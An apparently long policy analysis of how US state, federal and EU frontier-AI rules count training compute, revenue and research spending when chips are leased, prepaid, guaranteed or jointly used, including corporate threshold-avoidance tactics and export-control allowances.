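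The rating agencies don't agree on how to treat such deals either. Gonzales and Drake say that Moody's may add to a company's reported debt if the lease liability understates what the company will probably pay. IFR reports that S&P would normally treat the site's importance to Meta as a reason to consolidate it, but thinks Meta has enough freedom to leave. S&P also gives the guaranty a value of zero in this analysis. Yet Perera reports that S&P's case for the bonds' rating relies on the same guaranty, which S&P expects to cover the remaining debt in most plausible cases of non-renewal. The two positions can be consistent, because a guaranty can protect bondholders even if the guarantor is unlikely to have to pay. A regulator using a figure from S&P would need to know whether it measures what Meta is likely to pay or how well the bondholders are protected.

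### Questions from Congress and to the SEC

In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and three other Democrats wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American financial regulators. They cited Hyperion as an example of financing that conceals a company's true condition and lets it borrow more than it otherwise could (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They asked for a formal investigation of AI-related debt that would use the government's powers to compel financial data. In June, Warren promoted a bill that would require the council to publish a report on such data (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

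The senators worried that losses could spread to banks, insurers and pension funds. The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the off-balance-sheet risks that preceded the 2008 crisis. Neither the letter nor the article is about who could train a powerful model at Hyperion.

In July 2026 William Edick, a securities lawyer in Washington, asked the SEC for its records on Meta's accounting for the Blue Owl ventures, according to Law Street Media. The SEC oversees company accounts, but the request came from a private law firm and is not evidence that the SEC is investigating Meta.

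### If a compute rule copied the accounts

A compute rule could draw on company accounts, which auditors already check, by counting chips in data centres that a company owned, consolidated or recorded as leases. Hyperion would add nothing to Meta's total as a lease until 2029, when its leases begin, so the rule would not give regulators early warning of the plans. Such leases are common. Gonzales and Drake found that five large American technology companies had $969 billion of lease commitments at the end of 2025, of which $662 billion was for leases that had not begun.

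Once a lease begins, its length has little effect on how much computing power the tenant controls. If all of Hyperion's 2.064 gigawatts reached the computers, at 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, the site could power about 1.47 million chips. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two days. Meta could use all of them from the first day, whether the lease ran for four years or 20. A regulator who scaled the chip count by the recorded liability would count only 30% of them as Meta's in the example, or about 445,000.

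The gap would matter more for a spending threshold, which some American AI bills use. If the threshold counted lease liabilities, the same site could contribute $10.4 billion or $34.4 billion, depending on the tenant's forecast of whether it would renew. A regulator would find that forecast hard to disprove. Counting the rent paid each year would remove the need for the forecast, but the regulator would have to wait for the payments.

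Consolidation would be a risky test of whose chips to count. The harm might be small at Hyperion, because the venture's budget covers buildings and long-lived infrastructure, and Meta will probably buy the chips itself. But in the Anthropic deal described earlier, a special-purpose company also buys the chips. If a tenant did not have to consolidate such a company, a rule based only on consolidation would exclude the company's chips from the tenant's total, even if the tenant used all of them for one training run. A rule that also counted recorded leases would include the chips, but only if the contract qualified as a lease.

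Many cloud contracts are not leases under ASC 842, because the customer must control the use of an identifiable asset and a cloud provider usually decides which machines do the work. Meta reported $237.67 billion of other contractual commitments separately from its leases as of the end of March 2026, much of it for cloud capacity. It may also have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, less whatever the provider sells to other customers. This commitment resembles a guaranty, except that Meta gets computing in return if it has to pay. Counting the maximum now would assign Meta capacity that other companies may use, while counting only recorded liabilities would probably leave the capacity out until Meta had to buy it.

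## American state laws and federal drafts: training compute, revenue and research spending

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the AI models trained with the most computing. All three laws set a training threshold of 10^26 operations and put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither test mentions leases, guaranties or prepayments. Computing on rented chips still counts toward the training threshold, which depends on who used the computing. The revenue test depends on who controls the developer, so a backer's revenue usually doesn't count. Some federal proposals add a test of research spending, which could include the cost of rented computing, but they are vague about when a payment counts.

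### Two tests in three states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

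The definitions are nearly identical. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained one or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the increase in California's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns.

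Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model. It must also notify the state of serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties (up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones) apply only to large frontier developers. A developer therefore has a lot to gain from keeping a rich backer's revenue out of its total.

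New York's original law instead applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in aggregate, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the old article with one that has no compute-cost test. The 100-day run in the earlier example cost about $130 million, enough to make its developer a "large developer" under the original law even if the company had no revenue. Under the amended law, the same company has only the lighter duties.

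### What counts toward 10^26 operations

The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers. The definition doesn't mention failed experiments or computing used to produce artificial training data, so a developer could plausibly leave these out.

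In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. A company that trains on 30,000 rented chips has used their computing power, whoever owns them. The cloud provider that supplied the chips would not normally be the person who trained the model or "initiated the training".

The words about intention bring a developer under the law as soon as it starts training. The 100-day run passes 10^26 operations only on its 97th day, but a developer that plans the full run is a frontier developer from the first day. A company that has only signed a lease or prepaid for a cluster has not started training, although the contract might later help prove what it intended. The engrossed version of Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, predates the governor's signature and has no words about intention.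 It covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, which leaves more room to argue about an unfinished run.

The same wording is hard to apply when two companies train a model in turn. Suppose the first uses 8 × 10^25 operations and releases the model, and the second adds 3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. But the first company's model was below the threshold, and the second company used only 3 × 10^25 operations itself. Under a literal reading of the California and New York definitions, this frontier model could have no frontier developer. A state attorney general would reply that the total expressly includes the original run, and that the literal reading defeats the purpose of including it. That argument is easier to make in Illinois, where the definition does not refer to the computing that "the person has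 used".

### Affiliates and control

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries. New York and Illinois use the same definition. None of the three laws defines "control".

The phrase is familiar from American securities rules, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. A court might borrow that meaning, but the AI laws do not require it to. On any reading, a shareholder with 60% of the votes would normally have control and an ordinary lender would not. It is much harder to decide whether a 30% shareholder with several board seats and a veto over the budget has control.

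If a backer controls the developer, all of the backer's revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. The laws don't prorate it by the size of the backer's stake. Investments and loans that a developer receives are not revenue.

How to count customers' prepayments is less clear, because the laws don't define "gross revenues" either. Suppose a developer with no other income receives $600 million in December 2027 for services it will provide in 2028. Ordinary accounting would treat the money as 2028 revenue, which would make the company a large frontier developer in 2029. If the law counted cash receipts, the company would become one in 2028.

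New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded one must name only holders of 50% or more. These lists would help a regulator find shareholders, but not guarantors, landlords or lenders. And because only large frontier developers must register, a developer that wrongly leaves out a backer's revenue might never file a list naming that backer.

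### Four financing arrangements under the state laws

The table applies the definitions to four arrangements, assuming that the training run in each passes 10^26 operations.

| Arrangement | Is there a frontier developer? | Does another company's revenue count? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer rents its chips | Yes, the developer, because it "has used" the computing | Not the chip owner's, unless the two are affiliates |
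| Two companies train a model as a joint venture | Yes in New York and Illinois, where "person" includes a joint venture; less certain in California | A partner's counts if it controls the venture |
| A large company funds a new developer with no revenue | Yes, the new developer, because it "trained" the model | The funder's counts only if it is "controlling" the developer |
| An unrelated company guarantees the developer's lease | Yes, the developer; the guarantor has trained nothing | Not the guarantor's |

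A joint venture that is a company and does the training itself should be covered in all three states. Coverage is uncertain if the partners never form a company. Suppose two companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to a single model. New York and Illinois define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the partners can count as one developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. California's law doesn't define "person", so each partner could argue that it used only half that amount. If each partner had revenue of $300 million, treating them as one developer might also put them over the revenue threshold in New York and Illinois.

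An even split also makes the affiliate rules hard to apply, because neither partner controls the venture alone and the laws don't address joint control. Meta's Hyperion venture doesn't raise this problem because it will lease out a campus and won't train models itself. Meta would be the developer of any model Meta trained there.

The revenue test works worst for a new company with a large funder. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue gives a start-up $1 billion for 20% of its shares, and the start-up spends the money on a training run. The start-up can afford to comply, but it stays outside the stricter rules unless the funder controls it. If the funder could appoint most of the board, the start-up would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began the run. If the funder has less power than that, the result may depend on contract terms, such as a right to approve the budget or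 to be the only supplier of computing. In New York and Illinois, a funder that also sent engineers and helped choose what to train might count as acting in concert with the start-up.

A guaranty is weaker evidence of control than an investment. Google's right to take over Fluidstack's lease, described earlier, would give it power over a building after a default, but no power over the tenant's management before then. If Google did take over the site, it would become the developer only of models it trained there itself. Whether a guaranty counts as control matters little for Anthropic, which a $500 million test is expected to cover anyway, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, but it could decide whether a younger company is covered.

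California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether "large frontier developer" still covers "well-resourced frontier developers". The start-up with $1 billion fits that description better than it fits the revenue test. The department must also consider how easily outsiders can verify who is covered, which may count against a test that requires reading private contracts. Its recommendations go to the legislature, because an earlier proposal to let the attorney general adjust the law's scope was not adopted. New York's new AI office can make rules to implement that state's act, and could perhaps use this power to define control.

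### Pricing compute at market rates

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost test. It would have covered a model only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. The test used the developer's reasonable assessment of that price rather than what the developer had actually paid.

This approach removes the effect of discounts. At a market price of $1.80 an hour, the 72 million chip-hours of the 100-day run would count as about $130 million. If a cloud company that has invested in the developer charges only $1.00 an hour, the invoice comes to $72 million, but the model is still covered. The result would be the same if the developer owned the chips or received the computing free.

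Prepayments don't count either, which sometimes helps the developer. Suppose it had paid $2.50 an hour two years in advance, $180 million in all, and the market price had fallen to $1.30 by the time training began. At the market price, the run would cost $93.6 million, and the model would not be covered. It would be covered only if the market price were above about $1.39 an hour. As computing becomes cheaper, a test like this covers fewer runs of the same size unless legislators lower the dollar threshold.

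Determining the market price would also have caused disputes. Long contracts usually cost less per hour than computing rented on demand, so an average depends on how much of each it includes. With the dividing line at $1.39, a developer could defend an average above or below it. There may be no useful average for chips that few companies rent out. Still, a test based on market prices is much harder to manipulate through payment terms than one based on invoices, because a developer can't lower the result by moving a payment or getting a discount from a friendly supplier.

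### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that regulatory duties apply to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research, whether or not a particular model passes a compute threshold.

One reason to use a spending threshold is that the compute used in a single training run has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. Much of the danger depends on how the company as a whole behaves, including how well it protects its models from theft and what it does with unreleased ones. A high spending threshold would also exempt small firms, as a high compute threshold does.

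The main objection to a spending test is that a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. A compute threshold also misses dangerous models that are cheap to train, but a spending test can miss even a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if its developer spends little on anything else. The 100-day run, at $130 million, would fall far short of the $1 billion threshold in Ball's draft law.

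Legislators could keep a way to regulate individual models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts American bills with the European rules, which let regulators designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Research spending seems most useful as a second test, to decide which developers of powerful models should have the heaviest duties. Its clear advantage over revenue in that role is that it can cover a well-funded start-up that has sold nothing.

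### When a payment becomes research spending

Ball's (2025) draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would require a safety framework from any developer that, together with affiliates under common control, has spent at least $1 billion on AI-related research in the preceding 36 months. Unlike the state laws, it defines control, which can come from holding 25% of the votes, having the right to appoint most of the governing body, or having some other "controlling influence". A backer with 20% of the votes would therefore have control only if it had that appointment right or a controlling influence by other means.

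Anthropic's (2026) proposed federal framework combines all three kinds of test. It would cover a developer that built models taking more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the state threshold, and that either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The scope provisions do not mention affiliates, so as worded, a company could split revenue or research spending between two subsidiaries and stay below both amounts. This may only be because the framework is a policy outline and not a finished bill.

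Neither text mentions leases, commitments or prepayments. Anthropic doesn't define research spending. Ball counts expenditure that a company recognises under American accounting rules and that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, including "contracted services". Cloud computing for training would probably qualify. The cost of a cluster used mostly to serve customers might not count at all, even if the cluster was also used for some training.

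The timing matters as much as the definition. Suppose a start-up signs a three-year cloud contract for $2.4 billion, beginning in January 2027. It pays $1.2 billion at signing and $400 million in each of the three years, uses the same amount of computing every year, and does nothing but research. Its spending, in billions of dollars, depends on the method of counting:

| Method | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
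|---|---|---|---|
| The whole commitment at signing | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash when paid | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expense as the provider delivers the computing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion a year, the contract alone would make the start-up a covered developer in 2027 if commitments or cash payments counted. If only accounting expenses counted, the contract alone would never make it one, even though the start-up would spend $2.4 billion over three years.

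Ball's 36-month window makes the result less sensitive to the payment schedule. Accounting rules generally treat a prepayment as an asset until the provider delivers the service, so the start-up would probably record $800 million of expense a year and pass $1 billion at the end of March 2028. But a developer that newly crosses the threshold has 120 days to publish its framework, counted from the date the crossing first appears in its audited accounts. The accounts for 2028 would normally come out in early 2029, so the framework might not be due until the middle of that year, with about six months of the contract left. A regulator that wanted earlier notice would have to count commitments or prepayments separately. A guaranty would add almost nothing under either proposal, because the tenant pays for the computing and the guarantor has usually spent nothing.

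An earlier Anthropic proposal, the 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would have treated owners and renters of chips differently. It listed computing cost, revenue and research spending among the possible thresholds. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, the suggested amount was about $1 billion a year in research "or capital expenditures". A developer that bought $1.2 billion of chips would have crossed that threshold immediately, while one that rented similar chips for $300 million a year would not have crossed it on the rent alone.

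The 2026 version leaves out capital expenditure. If research spending means accounting expense, the two developers now look much alike, since the owner of chips that last five years would record $240 million a year in depreciation. If it means cash, the buyer still passes the threshold in the first year. Ball's phrase "GAAP-recognized expenditures" (GAAP being the American accounting rules) has the same ambiguity, because companies record an equipment purchase immediately but expense its cost over several years.

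### The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

The most prominent federal draft uses a revenue threshold, as the state laws do. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's binding requirements apply to "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test does not count the developer's own leases and prepayments, because they are costs.

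The federal draft may be more lenient than the state laws toward a start-up with no revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers as well. The three states define that category by compute alone, so a start-up has at least the lighter duties once it begins a large enough training run. Under the federal draft, it might have no duties unless the law counted the revenue of a company that controlled it.

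Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft is for public comment before formal introduction, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that its sponsors had not yet introduced it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought it unlikely to get through committee or the House because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. If it passed in that form, it would impose a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models, and the federal definitions of revenue and control would matter more than those in California, New York and Illinois.

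## The EU AI Act: cumulative training compute and early notice

The EU AI Act has no revenue or spending test like those in the American laws, and its training threshold applies equally to rented and owned chips. A developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, and it may know this before training starts. Leases and prepayments therefore matter mainly as evidence of what the developer knew and when.

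### The presumption and the two-week deadline

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider of a model classified this way must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

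Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

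These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation effective 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's other rules but did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The National Law Review also reports that the systemic-risk duties continue on schedule. Neither account mentions a change to the 10^25 figure.

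The Commission can change the threshold by adopting a delegated act, which adjusts details of existing legislation without a new law. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

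### When does a developer know?

Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains why notice is expected before training ends. Training takes considerable planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources", so providers can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. The European Commission concludes that a provider should estimate the total before it starts the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify; if it is lower, the provider should keep monitoring its actual and expected use. The Commission requires only that the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold.

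Neither Article 52 nor recital 112 mentions leases, reservations or prepayments. The recital refers to *allocating* computing, and a company can acquire chips long before it allocates them to a model. Suppose a developer signs a three-year lease in January for the 30,000 H100s of the earlier example, with delivery on 1 July. The lease shows that the developer will be able to cross the threshold within ten days of delivery, but not that it will do so, because it might use the chips to serve customers or to train many small models.

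On 15 May the developer decides to use the whole cluster to train one model for 100 days from 1 July. It can work out that the run will take about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, so notice is due by 29 May. If the developer put off the calculation until 30 June, it could claim to have until 14 July, but the Commission could reply that the result had been obvious since May. If the developer waited until the model crossed the threshold on 10 July and then took two weeks, its notice would be eight weeks late.

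A reservation can be much better evidence than a lease. If a cloud contract reserved 30,000 chips for 100 days to pre-train a named model, it would contain everything needed to estimate the training compute except the share of peak speed the chips would reach. Even at 30% of peak, the run would use nearly eight times the threshold, so the developer could hardly deny knowing when it signed that the run would cross it. A reservation of 3,600 chips for the same period would be less conclusive, because the run would exceed the threshold at 40% of peak (1.2 × 10^25 FLOP) but not at 30% (9.3 × 10^24).

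A prepayment is weaker evidence because it doesn't show what the computing is for. At $1.80 an hour, $20 million buys about 11 million chip-hours, enough for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak. If the developer divides those hours equally between two models, neither crosses the threshold. A guaranty shows even less. Either document could still help the Commission if internal plans linked the money to a particular training run.

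Outsiders don't know exactly when developers settle these plans. Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre relies on limited public information, estimate that developers are sufficiently certain of them one to three weeks before pre-training. Yet the early notice the study proposes would come three to four weeks before pre-training. The study also proposes a fuller notice after training and another when the model is final, because a regulator can learn little about the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet. This also weighs against treating a lease as knowledge that a model will meet the threshold, since a developer may sign one years before designing the model.

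The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "becomes known" means. The most defensible reading is that a lease or prepayment does not by itself start the two-week notice period, but a contract tied to a specific training run may.

### What counts toward the total

The European Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data that the developer keeps private. If the developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. If the developer starts from an existing model or merges several, the computing that trained those models counts too.

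The developer can leave out compute used for safety tests and for failed experiments whose results it discards. It can also leave out the training of a "parent" model used for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count either, because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data.

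A cloud bill can therefore be well above the regulatory total. Suppose a developer's invoices cover 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP:

| Use of the computing | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Private artificial data | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | 4 × 10^24 | No |

The regulatory total is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer had made the artificial data public, the total would be 9 × 10^24, although the invoices would be the same.

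### Who is the provider?

The Act's duties fall on whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. If company A hires company B to train a model and then sells it as its own, the European Commission treats A as the provider, even if B rented the chips and paid for them in advance. A landlord, cloud company or guarantor does not become a provider merely by supporting the project.

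If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. The EU counts compute per model, so if two partners each contributed 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the model's total would be 1.2 × 10^25. In California, each partner might argue that it had used only its own half. In the EU, the uncertainty is over who must notify, and since notice can be due before training, the partners would be wise to settle this in their contract.

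A second company may also modify a finished model. If it does so on behalf of the original provider, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the original provider must add the compute used for the modification to its total. An independent company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

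This test helps with a case that the American state laws handle badly, in which one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 3 × 10^25. The second company has used 37.5% of the original compute, so it becomes a provider in the EU. The first company's model was already above the European threshold, and the modified version is also presumed to pose systemic risk, so the second company must send its own notice.

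If a modifier can neither learn nor estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, it compares its own compute with a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and with a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP.

The one-third test also leaves a small gap. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company adds 2 × 10^24, or 22%. The finished model is over the threshold at 1.1 × 10^25, but the original was below it, and the second company added too little to count as a provider under the test. This can happen only if the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a smaller model could not cross the threshold with an addition of a third or less. The Commission could still find that the modification changed the model significantly, since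 the one-third figure is only indicative.

### Two measurements and the records behind them

The Joint Research Centre study describes the same two methods as the guidelines, one based on hardware and the other on parameters. The table lists the information each method needs and the records likely to contain it.

| Method | Information needed | Likely record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Number and type of chips | Lease, cloud contract, delivery record | Some chips may be idle or doing other work |
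| Hardware | Time used | Invoices for chip-hours, usage logs | One invoice may cover several models |
| Hardware | Share of peak speed | Monitoring data | Invoices seldom show it |
| Parameters | Size of the model | The developer's design files | Computing contracts don't need to state it |
| Parameters | Training tokens | Training logs, with data licences as a partial check | A developer may use the same data many times |

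The last weakness can cause large errors. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer ran 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. A regulator who relied on a licence for the 61 billion tokens would have underestimated the training compute by a factor of 164.

A cloud company can check hardware figures against its own records, but when chips are leased, the tenant runs them and may be the only one with usage data. The rent usually doesn't reveal usage, because it is the same whether the chips are busy or idle. The Commission might have trouble obtaining even a cloud company's records. Erben and colleagues find its authority under the AI Act unclear and think it may need voluntary cooperation or a new legal power.

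Invoices can still show that some training runs fell below the threshold. At the peak speed assumed earlier, H100s would need about 2.8 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations. At 40% of peak, they would need 6.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12.5 million at $1.80 an hour. A developer that bought one million chip-hours could not have crossed the threshold with those hours alone, even if it used faster low-precision arithmetic, whose operations the Commission counts equally.

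Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates for the same model differed by an average factor of about 1.4. They would require developers to report both estimates and compare the geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. If the hardware method gave 1.2 × 10^25 and the parameter method 8 × 10^24, the mean would be 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

The Commission lets the provider choose either method, subject to the 30% error margin. A developer that reported 8 × 10^24 in this example would need a good reason to distrust its hardware figure, which is 50% higher. But one that honestly reported 9 × 10^24 could have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. Reporting both figures would at least show the Commission which models were close enough to the threshold to warrant a check.

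### Avoision

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Such a tactic must comply with the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and make economic sense for the company. The paper sorts these tactics by whether a company escapes the AI Act altogether, uses one of its exemptions, or moves into a category with lighter duties. Because the Act is new, much of the paper's evidence comes from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover.

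Distillation could work the same way for training compute. A developer could train a large parent model, keep it private, and sell a smaller model distilled from it whose own training compute stayed below 10^25. The Commission could designate the smaller model based on its capabilities. It could also argue that the parent model is on the market, because the Commission includes models used internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. Whether training another model is such a process is open to dispute.

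A developer could also stop training just below the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn in *Beyond FLOPs* that this could leave models more prone to errors and bias than if training had continued. Leading companies would have little reason to do this, since they already train models with more than ten times as much compute as the threshold, but a smaller company near 10^25 FLOP has more reason to. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, a few per cent of the cost of the $12.5 million run above. The systemic-risk duties could cost much more.

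Companies have less to gain from how they are structured than under the American laws, because a start-up with no revenue has the same European duties as a rich company. The one-third test is easier to avoid by splitting work between affiliates. If one company used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, it would become a provider, because it would have used half the original amount. If two subsidiaries did half the work each, the first would add 25% and the second 20% of the compute behind the model it received, and neither would pass the test. The test has no rule for adding affiliates together. The Commission would have to argue that the two steps made one significant change, or that one company had the whole modification done on its behalf.

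A contract can also move the duties to another company. When a developer supplies a model outside the EU to a customer that builds it into a product it sells in the EU, the European Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, the customer becomes the provider. The Act still applies to the model, but the customer may never have seen the training logs or cloud invoices, so it would have to get the compute figure from the developer or estimate it.

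## American federal rules: from possessing a cluster to renting access

Federal rules have shifted from counting the computers a company possesses, as Executive Order 14110 did, to counting the computing power it can use through someone else. The remote-access export rule, in force since 19 November 2026, takes the newer approach. It can apply before access begins, so capacity a customer has prepaid for may count, but a guaranty that provides no access probably doesn't.

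### The cluster threshold

Under the executive order, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power to the government. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, had fast network links, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

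That takes about 100,000 H100s. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example has less than a third of this capacity, though it can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Its developer would have had to report the training run but not the cluster. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings would also have stayed below the threshold, because the order assessed each data centre alone. The order also didn't specify the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so counting 8-bit operations would have halved the number of chips needed.

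In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or if it planned to do either within six months. BIS never finalized the rule after President Trump revoked the order.

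The quoted words fit a company that buys its own chips, but not every way a developer can rent them. A developer that leases the machines themselves comes into possession of a cluster, while a cloud customer doesn't. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity doesn't possess a cluster, but it might be "developing" one if it designs the halls, power and cooling for a particular set of machines. If a special-purpose company bought 100,000 H100s and leased them to a developer, the company would have acquired the cluster and the developer would have come into possession of it, so both might have had to report the same chips. A lender that seized the chips after a default would also have come into possession of the cluster.

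A guarantor would have had nothing to report until it took over the machines. A prepayment could have mattered before the developer had the machines, as evidence that it planned to acquire them. If a developer paid in January for a cluster due on 1 December, the payment itself would not have triggered a report, but from June the developer would have been planning to acquire the cluster within six months.

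### The Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, just before the Biden administration ended. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for allies and small orders. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the small-order exception allowed exports of up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per calendar year to each "ultimate consignee", the company that receives the goods in the end.

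TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, that is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP.

Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed and halves the number of bits, so their product stays the same, which removes the ambiguity about precision in the cluster threshold. The allowance came to 1,699 H100s, which matches the White House's description at the time of "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs".

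The allowance limited how many chips a company could receive in a year, not how many it could hold. A customer could have received 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 in January. The allowance also applied to whoever received the hardware. If a cloud company received 1,600 H100s and rented them all to one customer, the chips would have used most of the cloud company's allowance and none of the customer's. That customer could have rented 8,000 chips from five such companies without any of them exceeding the limit.

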